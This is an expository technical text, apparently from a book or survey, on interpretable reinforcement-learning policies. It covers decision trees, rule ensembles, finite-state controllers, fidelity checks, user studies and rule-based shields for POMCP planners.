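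Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoid the conversion, so the inspector reads the same tree that the developer trained. Their method, SYMPOL, uses hard tests whenever the agent acts and treats them as soft only when calculating how to change the tree.

Hard trees are unstable to train. A change to the test at the top can send most states down different branches, which makes the lower tests useless. The agent then behaves differently and collects different data, which can cause further large changes. SYMPOL counters this by gathering more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and by averaging each update over more examples. Removing any of SYMPOL's main design changes lowered performance.

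Marton and colleagues compared average rewards over 25 test runs for each method:

| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 241 | −191 |
| SYMPOL | 500 | −57 | −323 |
| Tree distilled from the network, depth 8 | 476 | −150 | −854 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −124 | −310 |
| The soft tree after conversion | 128 | −221 | −1,343 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes (tests and leaves), compared with 292 for the distilled trees in the table. But the neural network scored far higher on Lunar Lander, so an agent can perform poorly even when a tree describes it exactly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports the same scores for SYMPOL. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees with single-feature tests may not suit tasks governed by physics. On grid worlds with distinct objects, SYMPOL often matched the neural network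 and sometimes beat it.

Reading one of these trees revealed a fault that did not show in the agent's rewards. In DistShift, an agent has to get past lava to a goal that is always in the same corner. The trained agent reached the goal every time, but its tree showed that it only kept an empty cell on its left and avoided stepping into lava. It was following the wall and had not learned to look for the goal.

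When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then trained it with random positions, and the new tree did identify the goal. Neural networks had the same fault, but nobody could have found it by reading their weights. However, DistShift was designed to reveal this kind of fault, so the researchers had a good idea of what to look for.

SYMPOL's policy is a tree, but the part of the system that estimates future reward during training is still an opaque neural network. An inspector can read when the agent turns left, but not how much reward the network estimated would follow.

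### Programs

A program can express things a tree can't easily represent, such as arithmetic on several features or a memory of recent inputs. There are also far more possible programs than trees of similar length, and a small change to a program's text can completely change its behaviour.

"Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning" (Verma et al., 2018) uses a trained neural network to guide the search for a program. The developer provides a small programming language and a sketch, which is an outline of a program with some parts left open. The search looks for the program that fits the sketch and acts as much like the network as possible. It runs the current program, computes the network's actions in the situations the program reached, and tries small changes to bring the program's actions closer to the network's. In a car-racing simulator, the resulting programs drove more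 smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to new tracks.

The network has no role once the program is driving, so an inspector can ignore it. But the network affects which programs the search can find. If its strategy is too complicated for the sketch to express, the closest imitation may drive badly, for the same reason that VIPER failed on FrozenLake. The sketch also limits the search, much as a rule template limits XPOMCP.

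A short program may still be impossible to understand if nobody knows what its inputs mean. The rule "If feature 12 is above 0.3, turn left" is simple, but it explains very little if feature 12 is the output of a neural network that processes camera images. Most of the difficulty is then in interpreting the network.

Researchers usually choose meaningful input features themselves. For example, for a battle in the video game StarCraft II, Silva and colleagues replaced the screen with 37 numbers describing the allied units and the visible enemies. In a simulated forest fire, each drone received its distances to the two fires and signals showing which was closer.

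The drones' hard tree never used the actions for flying south or east. This made sense because the simulated fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest, but the tree would fail if the wind changed. The researchers could see this shortcut because the features and actions had plain meanings.

### Rule ensembles

A decision tree sends each state down one branch. In a rule ensemble, several rules can apply at once, and each adds to or subtracts from the estimated value of an action. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, learn a separate set of rules for each action a:

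Q(s, a) = β₁φ₁(s) + β₂φ₂(s) + … + βₖφₖ(s)

Each φ is a condition that equals 1 if it holds in state s and 0 otherwise, and each β is the weight of the corresponding rule. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

Training looks for conditions and weights that minimise the squared difference between these totals and a target. The target for each recorded step is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the best next action. To update a set of rules, the algorithm removes the rule with the smallest weight, adds the condition that is expected to reduce the error most, and recalculates all the weights. It repeats this until the error stops falling or it reaches a set limit.

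With ten rules per action, the ensembles scored close to the best of four standard methods on six of seven small tasks. The exception was Taxi, in which the agent picks up passengers and drives them to their destinations. There the ensemble scored −21.49, compared with 10.60 for a method that stores a separate value for every state and action. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score to ten rules per action being too few for a more complicated task.

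Adding rules doesn't necessarily help. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the researchers tried between 5 and 50 rules per action. Ten rules gave the highest reward, while 50 gave the highest success rate. The researchers suggest that larger sets overfitted, picking up accidental patterns in the training data.

Each rule is short, but the reader has to add up the ones that apply. In the blackjack version, one rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking if the player has at least 20. Another subtracts 0.538 if the dealer shows at least 9 and the player has at most 20. With a hand of 20 against a 9, both apply, and together they lower the value of sticking by 0.189.

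The negative weight means only that sticking is worth less against a strong dealer, though Yang and colleagues interpret it as suggesting that drawing another card could be better. A separate rule lowers the value of drawing by 0.769 for a player with 17 or more and no ace. To know what the agent will do, an inspector has to find every rule that applies to each action and compare the totals.

Unlike a tree of actions, the rules show how the agent arrived at its estimates. The difference in value between two actions is exactly the sum of the individual rules' contributions. This resembles reward decomposition, except that each part corresponds to a feature of the situation instead of a source of reward.

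### Finite-state controllers

The trees and rule ensembles above choose an action from the current observation. For partially observable tasks, a finite-state controller adds a few memory nodes, as in the policy graph Kaelbling and colleagues drew for the Tiger problem.

Written as a table, the optimal long-run policy has five nodes:

| Node | Action | Next node after a growl on the left | Next node after a growl on the right |
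|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Listen | Left leads by 1 | Right leads by 1 |
| Left leads by 1 | Listen | Left leads by 2 | Even |
| Right leads by 1 | Listen | Even | Right leads by 2 |
| Left leads by 2 | Open right door | Even | Even |
| Right leads by 2 | Open left door | Even | Even |

The agent starts at "Even" and returns there after it opens a door, regardless of what it hears. The controller never calculates a probability, so an inspector can predict the next action without using Bayes' rule.

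Together with a model of the task, a controller also makes exact calculations possible. Each combination of a state and a memory node leads to the next with a known probability, and no choices remain. In Tiger, this gives the exact performance of controllers that wait for different leads:

| Lead required | Nodes | Chance of opening the right door | Average listens per round | Average reward per round | Average reward per step |
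|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 85.0% | 1.0 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 5 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 7 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.98 |

Waiting for a lead of three earns more per round, but the rounds take longer, so a lead of two earns more over time. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the tiger might prefer the third controller, which meets it in about one round in 180 instead of one in 33. Making the same comparison with POMCP would take many test runs, and the results would still be only estimates.

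Good controllers, like good trees, are hard to find because the number of candidates grows rapidly with size. In Tiger, each node of a controller with n nodes can have any of three actions and any of n² pairs of next nodes. That gives (3n²)ⁿ possible controllers, or about 2.4 billion with five nodes. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five, which takes 11 nodes. There are about 10²⁸ controllers of that size, though many differ only in how their nodes are numbered.

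Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* that for common goals with no time limit, such as maximizing the probability of reaching a target, the best policy may need unlimited memory, which no finite controller has. No algorithm can always decide whether a given policy is optimal for such a goal. Developers therefore look for a small controller that does well, without expecting to prove that no controller of any size does better.

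Bork and colleagues compare two existing tools. PAYNT, on which DTPAYNT builds, searches for a good controller of a fixed small size and allows a larger one if that fails. It usually finds good, compact controllers, but the search takes too much computation when the task needs more memory. Storm explores the beliefs the agent could reach. It can handle larger problems, but it produces a table with more entries than the task has states. It also has to stop exploring at some point, which can make the policy worse.

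Their own method turns such a table into a controller by adapting L*, an algorithm for learning automata from questions:

1. Ask the existing policy which action it would take after various sequences of observations.
2. Put sequences in the same memory node if they lead to the same actions from then on.
3. Compare the resulting controller with the table.
4. If they disagree on some sequence, use it to correct the controller, and repeat.

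In Tiger, for example, the growl sequences "left" and "left, right, left" both contain one more growl from the left than from the right. The optimal policy acts the same way after either sequence, so both belong in the same node.

The table may contain no action for some sequences, usually because Storm stopped exploring before it reached them. The method can fill these gaps with the action the unfinished controller already gives. If the task has a simple underlying pattern, the completed controller may perform better than the original policy. Bork and colleagues report that this often happened in their experiments and that the controllers were much smaller than the tables.

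On simpler problems, the results were often close to the best known ones, most of which came from PAYNT. PAYNT could not handle the harder problems, so there were no results to compare the controllers with. Bork and colleagues argue that the good results on simple problems justify some trust in the results on harder ones. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how far those results are from the optimum.

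An improved controller no longer describes the original policy exactly, so the agent has to run the controller instead of that policy. Applying the method to POMCP would be harder because the algorithm requires one answer for each sequence of observations, and POMCP's choices vary from run to run.

Researchers are also using neural networks to find controllers, as in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

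### Planning code written by language models

Language models can write a policy or part of a planner as ordinary code. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked a language model to write several Python heuristics for each kind of classical planning task. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, and a planner uses it to decide which states to explore first. They tested the candidates on training tasks and kept the best one. The selected heuristics solved more new tasks than standard general-purpose heuristics did.

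The plans in this system follow the rules of the task model even if the heuristic is wrong. Suppose a heuristic for the toll gate problem counts only the distance to the gate and ignores the need for cash. The planner would first explore driving straight there. But the task model requires cash to pay the toll, so the planner would have to go back and try the cash machine. A bad heuristic can still make the search slower or the plan less efficient than necessary.

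This guarantee comes from the search and the task model, not from the code being readable. If a language model writes a program that produces the plan directly, without a search, a bug in that program can give the agent a faulty plan. A separate program can still check each plan before the agent carries it out, but each check covers only that plan.

An inspector also learns less from reading a heuristic than from reading a policy. The code shows how the planner ranks states, but the plan depends on the whole search. As with POMCP, the inspector still has to run the planner to find out what the agent will do in a new task.

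## Checking that an explanation is true of the agent and usable by people

A rule or tree that describes another agent is useful only if it matches that agent and people can work with it. An inspector can test the match in five ways:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on held-out traces | Rules that fit only the steps used to make them | Errors in situations that seldom arise |
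| Agreement on states the surrogate reaches | Small errors that lead the surrogate off the agent's path | Errors in states that only the agent reaches |
| Coverage of rare states | Missing rules for unusual decisions | Situations nobody thought to include |
| Stability when traces are resampled | Rules that depend on a handful of steps | Mistakes that every sample leads to |
| Recovery of planted faults | Methods that can't find a known kind of fault | Other kinds of fault |

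An inspector with only a log can check held-out traces, stability, and any rare states the log contains. The other checks require running the agent.

### Agreement on held-out traces

The basic check is to fit the explanation to some of the traces and measure its fidelity on the rest. Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, did this in Wumpus World, a game in which an agent has to find gold in a cave and bring it back to the entrance. They recorded one agent that follows handwritten logical rules and three neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, then fitted a decision tree to 80% of each agent's decisions. Each tree agreed with its agent on about 70% of the remaining decisions.

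More data might not have helped much. The trees received only what the agent could sense at that moment, while the logic agent also keeps a record of which cells it has visited and where the pits could be. Two situations can therefore give the tree identical inputs even though the agent has good reason to treat them differently.

Randomness in an agent's choices also limits fidelity. If POMCP listens in 80% of its runs from a certain belief and opens a door in the other 20%, no fixed rule can match more than 80% of its choices there. A second copy of POMCP would match the first only 68% of the time. An inspector should therefore measure how often the agent repeats its choice from the same belief before judging a rule's score.

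High agreement on single steps can hide much lower agreement on whole runs. The rule that Mazzi and colleagues extracted for the speed-choosing robot failed on 33 of 3,500 steps, in runs of 35 steps. If the violations are independent, the chance that the rule matches every step of a run is

(1 − 33/3,500)³⁵ ≈ 0.72

With 99% agreement over 100 steps, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Violations often cluster, though. The 33 violations could all have happened in one of the 100 runs or in 33 different ones, so the rule fully matched between 67% and 99% of the runs. An inspector who has the traces can count the matching runs instead of assuming that violations are independent. Since the solver fitted the rule to these runs, new ones would probably match less often.

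### States the surrogate reaches

In the second check, the inspector runs the surrogate and, as in DAgger, queries the agent for the action it would have taken in each state the surrogate reaches.

Pawlicki and colleagues' tree for the logic agent would fail this check immediately. One of its rules is to turn if the agent is at the entrance without the gold and senses no breeze or bump. Every game starts in that situation, and turning doesn't change it. An agent controlled by the tree would turn on the spot until the game ended, whereas the real agent wins about half its games.

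Much higher agreement doesn't rule out such failures. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) describes decision trees that copied car-driving programs. The largest trees agreed with the original programs on more than 99.9% of held-out decisions, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

A surrogate may also reach states that the agent would never visit, and disagreement there reveals little about the agent's normal behaviour. Bewley therefore treats the states the agent visits as the default for testing a description, and recommends choosing other states only to answer a particular question.

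### Rare states

Overall agreement depends mostly on common decisions. The Wumpus World logic agent has one arrow, which it shoots when it is certain that the Wumpus is straight ahead, but its tree contains no rule for shooting. The agent wins about half its games, in 23 steps on average, and reaches the 100-step limit in the others, so games average about 61 steps. Because each game contains at most one shot, the missing rule lowers agreement by less than two percentage points.

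Reporting agreement separately for each action would show that the tree correctly predicts none of the shots. The inspector can also use the difference between the best and worst Q-values, as VIPER does, to select states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. If the log contains too few of these states, the inspector needs a simulator to create more.

### Resampling the traces

To test stability, the inspector draws a new set of runs at random from the log, allowing repeats, and extracts the rules again. After doing this perhaps 100 times, the inspector can see from the spread of each threshold how much it depends on particular runs. Drawing whole runs is better than drawing single steps, because steps within a run tend to be alike.

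The Wumpus World results suggest that such a test would be worthwhile. In one experiment on a 4 × 4 cave, the logic agent's tree had nine rules and the tree for the network with memory had 13. In another experiment on caves of that size, the trees had seven and 15. Trees with different wording may still make similar decisions, so the inspector should also compare their actions on a common set of states.

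A stable rule can still be wrong. Most resampled logs of the logic agent would probably produce a tree with no rule for shooting, because shots are rare in all of them.

### Planting faults

A planted-fault test checks whether an explanation method would expose a fault in an agent. The tester makes faulty copies of the agent, for example by giving a planner too few particles, and mixes them with sound copies. Someone who doesn't know which are which then applies the method. The tester counts how many faults this person misses and how often they flag a sound copy as faulty.

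XPOMCP found nearly all the planted errors in Tiger, but the researchers who planted them also wrote the template. The evidence would be stronger if different people did these two tasks, and if more faults were planted. A method that finds all ten planted faults could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, since a method with that rate would find all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even a large test supports claims only about faults similar to the planted ones.

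If an agent's rules are known, the inspector can run a similar test by checking whether the method recovers them. Pawlicki and colleagues' logic agent is well suited to this, although they used it mainly as a benchmark for the networks. They counted two rules as a match if at least 60% of the conditions found in either rule appeared in both.

| Agent | Games won | Rules in its tree | Rules matching the logic agent's tree |
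|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 31.5% | 12 | 4 |
| Network with larger rewards for exploring | 38.0% | 12 | 5 |
| The same, with a memory of what it sensed | 45.2% | 13 | 7 |
| Logic agent | 50.8% | 9 | – |

The researchers conclude that the networks rely on largely different rules from the logic agent, and that networks more closely aligned with the agent perform better. The second conclusion is tentative because there are only three networks. As the researchers partly acknowledge, it is also hard to tell how much of the difference in rules comes from errors in the trees. The logic agent's tree omits the agent's shooting rule and would never leave the entrance, so a network that differs from this tree may not differ from the agent.

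Matching rules this way also ignores their actions. At the entrance, without the gold or a breeze, the logic agent's tree turns and the exploring network's tree moves forward, yet the conditions of these two rules overlap by 75%. A more direct test would be to give both agents the same situations and compare what they do.

### A better agent or a better description

Bewley argues that people who build surrogates often confuse two aims. They may want a readable agent to replace the original, or a description of an original that will stay in use. The argument extends Zhou's 2004 critique of research on extracting rules from neural networks. When a network gives a wrong answer, a rule that corrects the mistake does better at the task but describes the network less accurately. This conflict disappears only if the network's answers are perfect and no others would be equally good.

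An agent seldom has a single correct action in each state, so Bewley replaces correctness with the average reward a policy earns. But tuning a surrogate to earn more reward may stop it from reproducing the agent's faults, which an inspector is looking for.

The basic network in Wumpus World has such a fault. After bumping into a wall, it turned in only 83 of 2,030 cases and walked into the wall again in the other 96%. A tree tuned for reward would probably learn to turn, which would avoid the penalty for hitting the wall and might win more games. But a reader of this tree would wrongly believe that the network turns away from walls.

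Pawlicki and colleagues mention a total of 200,000 recorded decisions for the network with memory. If the log for the basic network was about as long, correcting all 1,947 collisions would lower the fidelity score by only about one percentage point.

The improved tree would also hide a likely cause of the fault. The network loses 5 points for hitting a wall and 1 for taking a step, and each later reward counts for 10% less than the one before. The total penalty for walking into a wall forever is therefore at most 60 points, while the penalty for death is 1,000. Pawlicki and colleagues suggest that the network walks into walls because the penalty is small and doing so avoids the risk of falling into a pit. For the exploring network, they raised the wall penalty to 50 and cut the death penalty to 100, among other changes, and bumps no longer appeared in its tree. A developer who had read only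 the improved tree would have had no reason to adjust these penalties.

Bewley concludes that researchers should choose one aim and ignore the measure for the other. This is sound advice for training a surrogate, but Bewley goes too far in also rejecting reward as a way to evaluate a surrogate trained for fidelity. A perfect copy would earn the same average reward as the agent, so a large difference proves that the copy is wrong somewhere. The tree that turns forever at the cave entrance would fail this test. Equal rewards are weak evidence that the copy is faithful, because two policies can earn the same amount in different ways.

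### Describing values and dynamics as well as actions

A surrogate that only predicts actions may reproduce a fault without showing that it is one. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, therefore fit one tree to the agent's actions, the rewards that follow and the way the situation changes. The method needs only a log of states, actions and rewards in order:

1. For each step, add up the discounted rewards that followed, to estimate the state's value. Subtract the state from the next one to find how it changed.
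2. For each possible test, calculate how much it would reduce the variation in actions (Q_A), values (Q_V) and changes (Q_D) within the resulting groups.
3. Choose the test with the highest score, θ₁Q_A/I_A + θ₂Q_V/I_V + θ₃Q_D/I_D. Each I is the variation in the whole log, which puts the three terms on a common scale, and the weights θ set their importance.
4. Keep splitting the group with the most remaining variation until the tree reaches its size limit.
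5. Calculate how often the agent moves from each leaf to each other leaf.

With all the weight on actions, this is close to an ordinary surrogate. Bewley and Lawry tested other weights on a simple task in which a vehicle moves along a straight road. With equal weights, trees of 200 leaves predicted actions almost as well as trees fitted to actions alone. The difference was largest at 50 to 100 leaves, so the extra information reduces fidelity more in smaller trees, the ones people have some chance of reading.

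They then applied the method to Lunar Lander, using the highest-scoring agent in a public collection. The tree revealed weaknesses that weren't visible in the agent's high average reward. Although the task is symmetric, the agent earned more when it approached the landing zone from the left. From the right, it took a wider path and sometimes missed the zone, and then had to shuffle along the ground. It also tended to overshoot when correcting a tilt to one side.

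The tree had 450 leaves, so the researchers found the pattern by plotting its predictions rather than reading it. Some plots showed paths they had assembled from the tree, which the agent might never have taken. Running the agent from mirrored starting positions would be a simple way to confirm the asymmetry.

### Reading a policy by hand

A faithful explanation can still be too hard to use. To test this, Silva and colleagues gave each of 15 people a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network for balancing the pole in cart-pole. A rule list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action and every "no" leads to the next rule. Participants worked out by hand what each policy would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. The researchers also timed them.

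Participants rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the calculations less frustrating. When shown the full network afterwards, participants consistently said they would have given up on it.

The study shows that small trees and rule lists are easier to work through than even a simplified network. However, Silva and colleagues report only ratings and times, not how many predictions were correct, so participants who were quick and satisfied could still have predicted wrongly.

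Their participants also read policies that could control the agent directly. A person can follow a surrogate tree correctly and still mispredict the agent. Suppose a tree has 70% fidelity, people apply it correctly 90% of the time, and there are two possible actions. If the errors are independent, people will predict the agent correctly 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). A user study of a surrogate should therefore score predictions against the agent's actions, not the tree's.

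*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) measured correct predictions. Participants answered about 1.2 more questions correctly with a tree than with a written description, although they preferred to use the description. But people with little computing experience answered about 2.2 more questions correctly with a modified version of the description than with the tree. An inspector who chose a format by its popularity or average score could choose badly for some readers.

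### Tests of understanding

User studies are uncommon in this field. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey that found them in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that many studies rely on participants' self-reported confidence or understanding, which doesn't show whether an explanation helps them do anything.

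Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
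|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Written statement of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants thought they understood the written statement almost as well as the video, but they did little better with it than by guessing. They rated the reward forecast lowest but did second best with it. Their success with the forecast came mainly from one goal, since only the forecast for the agent trying to lose a life showed negative rewards.

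Some explanations seem to have misled people. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants who felt very confident after reading the agent's next action were right only 21% of the time. Towers and colleagues note that in two earlier studies, with different tasks, people also performed poorly but were highly confident.

The study did not include rules or decision trees, and a single action or saliency map may contain too little information to reveal a goal. The researchers also say some participants found the instructions confusing. Still, the results are strong evidence against using people's ratings to decide which explanation works.

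People may also give similar ratings to explanations with different content. *ACTER* (2024) compared explanations that identify which actions led to an outcome with explanations that also offer actions that would have changed it. Participants' ratings of satisfaction, completeness, reliability and trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the two.

### Working with an agent people can read

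*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a readable policy improves teamwork. Its 50 participants played Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup, with a computer-controlled partner. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the players to pass each other ingredients, while in the other they could work alone but would earn more by sharing.

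The researchers divided participants into five groups of ten. Two groups had the same partner, controlled by a fixed decision tree, but only one of them could see the tree between rounds. Seeing it gave no measurable benefit, though with such small groups the study could have missed a modest one. The pruned trees also had only two or three leaves, so people may have learned as much by playing as by seeing the tree.

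A third group could edit the tree between rounds. In the second kitchen, these participants improved over time and did better than both groups with a fixed tree, but editing made no significant difference in the first kitchen. The improvement doesn't prove that participants understood the original policy, since they could replace it with a better one. The fourth group's partner used recent play to retrain its own tree. It also improved in the second kitchen, but participants found it less fluent to work with than a tree they could edit.

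The fifth group's partner, a neural network that nobody could read, outperformed all the tree-based partners in the first kitchen and all except the editable one in the second. But the network was already the stronger player, scoring 403 in the first kitchen and 295 in the second in simulations before the study, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. The result therefore shows that teams perform worse when the readable policy is weaker, not that readability itself harms teamwork.

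But more explanation can slow people down. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), people worked with a robot to build a house. Novices finished significantly faster with information about the robot's status than with support based on its decision tree. Experts were faster when they saw only the robot's low-level policy than when they saw the complete policy. Yet participants trusted the robot more with decision-tree support than with no explanation, so their trust did not reliably indicate which explanation would help them finish sooner.

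## Using extracted rules to block actions while the planner runs

A rule extracted from traces normally only describes an agent's behavior, and the agent can break it at any time. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) turned such rules into a shield that removes forbidden actions from POMCP's options while it runs. The rule then partly determines what the agent does, so an inspector who reads it also learns something about future runs.

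### From a rule to a shield

The expert writes a template and the solver fits its thresholds, as in XPOMCP. Before each search, the shield tests every action at the agent's current belief:

1. If no rule covers the action, keep it.
2. If the belief satisfies the action's rule, keep it.
3. If the belief breaks the rule but is within a Hellinger distance of 0.1 of any of 1,000 stored beliefs that satisfy it, keep the action anyway.
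4. Otherwise, remove it.
5. If no actions are left, allow only a default safe action, which the expert has chosen in advance.

POMCP then searches as usual, but its first action has to be one of those that remain.

In Tiger, the extracted rules allow listening while both doors are at or below 0.847 and opening a door at 0.966. After one growl, the belief is 0.85. The shield blocks opening either door, because even the likelier one is a distance of 0.15 from satisfying its rule. Listening also narrowly breaks its rule, but the tolerance in step 3 allows it. After two growls on the same side, the belief is 0.97, and the shield allows only opening the safer door. POMCP has only one action available at either belief, so in Tiger the shield effectively replaces it with a readable policy. In the larger tasks, the shield restricts a single action and the planner still chooses among the others.

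Mazzi and colleagues included the tolerance because a short template leaves out relevant details and because POMCP may reach beliefs missing from the traces. They suggest that a shield with a 5% limit on collision risk should refuse a risk of 40% but might accept 5.2%. However, the tolerance weakens any hard constraint the expert sets. If the Tiger threshold were 0.90, a tolerance of 0.1 could let the agent open a door at a confidence of about 0.80, doubling the risk of meeting the tiger. This causes no problem in Tiger only because exact beliefs jump from 0.85 to 0.97.

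The shield checks only the first action of each simulated future. After that, POMCP follows a single particle as if it were the true state, so it has no belief to compare with the rule. The simulated agent may therefore take later actions that the shield would block in reality, and rewards from those actions can raise the estimated value of the first action. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) criticises POMCP-based shielding methods for this reason. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli list shielding later actions as future work in a short workshop paper, *Rule-based Shield Synthesis for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning*.

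### Setting a limit on risk

In their 2023 article, Mazzi and colleagues let the expert limit the probability of a bad outcome. In velocity regulation, the chance of a collision at full speed is

r = 0.028p₀ + 0.11p₁ + 0.25p₂

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The template is "go fast exactly when p₀ ≥ x₁ or p₂ ≤ x₂". A hard constraint requires r to be below 5% when p₀ = x₁, p₂ = x₂ and p₁ makes up the rest. The solver then looks for the thresholds that fit the most recorded decisions without breaking this constraint.

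With a small planted error, it chose x₁ = 0.910 and x₂ = 0.011. Mazzi and colleagues report that the collision risk under this rule is 3.3% in the worst case. The probabilities they print actually give a slightly higher figure:

0.910 × 0.028 + 0.079 × 0.11 + 0.011 × 0.25 ≈ 0.037

For their largest planted error, the same calculation gives 5.2%, which is over the limit, although they report 4.6%.

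A bigger problem is that the template requires only one of the two conditions to hold. If both were required, the worst case would be a p₀ of 0.910 with the rest of the belief on heavy obstruction, where the risk is 4.8%. Because one is enough, the robot can also go fast when it is almost sure of light obstruction, at a risk of 11%, more than twice the limit. The tolerance can let through further violations. In one recorded decision to go fast, the belief was (0.775, 0.196, 0.029) and the risk was 5.05%, but the belief was only 0.041 from the rule, so the shield would have allowed it.

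An expert who wants the limit to hold for every decision could apply it directly to the current belief, by blocking full speed whenever r is 5% or more and setting the tolerance to zero. This rule needs no traces, but it limits the risk of each decision, not of a whole run. A robot that took a 5% risk at each of the 35 steps in a run would have an 83% chance of at least one collision.

### Results on Tiger, velocity regulation and Rocksample

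The researchers gave POMCP a faulty setting, learned a rule from its traces, and ran the faulty planner again with the rule as a shield. The faulty setting was too few particles in Rocksample and a reward range set too low in the other tasks. The table gives the 2023 results.

| Task | Setting | Reward without shield | Reward with shield | Decisions changed | Seconds without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
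| Tiger | 110 (correct) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Tiger | 85 | 3.60 | 3.70 | 4 | 0.07, 0.06 |
| Tiger | 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 | 0.04, 0.05 |
| Velocity regulation | 103 (correct) | 24.72 | 26.05 | 7 | 10.17, 10.12 |
| Velocity regulation | 90 | 18.03 | 22.68 | 12 | 10.17, 10.17 |
| Velocity regulation | 70 | 4.94 | 8.97 | 51 | 10.28, 10.38 |
| Velocity regulation | 50 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 171 | 10.37, 10.44 |
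| Rocksample | 16,384 particles | 13.01 | 13.14 | 15 | 14.29, 17.11 |
| Rocksample | 4,096 particles | 10.21 | 11.98 | 135 | 4.12, 4.64 |
| Rocksample | 2,048 particles | 8.83 | 10.25 | 237 | 2.13, 2.43 |
| Battery | 60 (correct) | 46.79 | 48.82 | 6 | 0.92, 0.92 |
| Battery | 20 | 34.49 | 43.04 | 22 | 1.55, 1.13 |
| Battery | 5 | 30.29 | 42.52 | 155 | 1.28, 1.04 |

In Tiger, the shield restored the optimal reward regardless of the fault. In the 2021 paper, it also did so for reward ranges of 80 and 60, where the unshielded agent earned 3.59 and 3.09.

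For velocity regulation, the 2021 and 2023 results are identical to the last digit, so they count as one experiment. Yet the papers describe different templates. The 2021 template had a third condition and no risk limit. The results therefore can't show whether the risk limit made the robot any safer.

Mazzi and colleagues emphasise relative gains, which reach 137% in velocity regulation, but that figure is large mainly because the unshielded reward was close to zero. The share of lost reward that the shield restored is a more useful measure. In velocity regulation, the shield restored about 70% of the reward lost to the smallest fault, 20% for the next and 4% for the largest, where the gain was not statistically significant. The researchers explain that the shield restricts only full speed, while the faulty planner also made many poor choices between slow and medium.

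It is harder to tell how many accidents the shield prevented. Without it, 31 of 100 velocity regulation runs failed in the worst case, but the article doesn't report how many failed with it. The number of decisions the shield changed in Rocksample is also uncertain. It exactly matches the number of unsafe samples in the original traces, so the researchers may have counted those samples instead of the shield's changes in the new runs.

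The shield added almost no time in Tiger or velocity regulation. In Rocksample it added 8% to 20%, perhaps because a robot blocked from sampling a rock of doubtful value spends more steps checking it. The shield can still save time overall. With 2,048 particles and a shield, the robot scored about the same as with 4,096 particles and no shield, and took 2.4 seconds instead of 4.1.

### A robot with a limited battery

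In the battery task, a robot has to cross 35 segments to reach its goal. It has a ten-unit battery and an 80% chance of using one unit on each segment. It can recharge only at stations, which are three to six segments apart. Its battery sensor reads too high 5% of the time and too low another 5%. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −5 for recharging, and −100 for running out of power between stations.

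A bad decision at one station may cause a failure several segments later, so the template uses the probability of reaching the next station. If that station is three segments away, the probability is

0.04b₁ + 0.36b₂ + (b₃ + b₄ + … + b₁₀)

where bᵢ is the probability that the battery has i units left. With two units, for example, the robot gets there only if it uses no power on at least one of the first two segments, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The rule is to recharge exactly when the robot is at a station and its chance of reaching the next one is below u.

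The solver set u at about 0.99 for all three reward ranges, even though the most faulty planner ran out of power in 11 of 100 runs. At that value, a robot that is sure it has at least two units should recharge once the chance of having exactly two exceeds about 1.6%.

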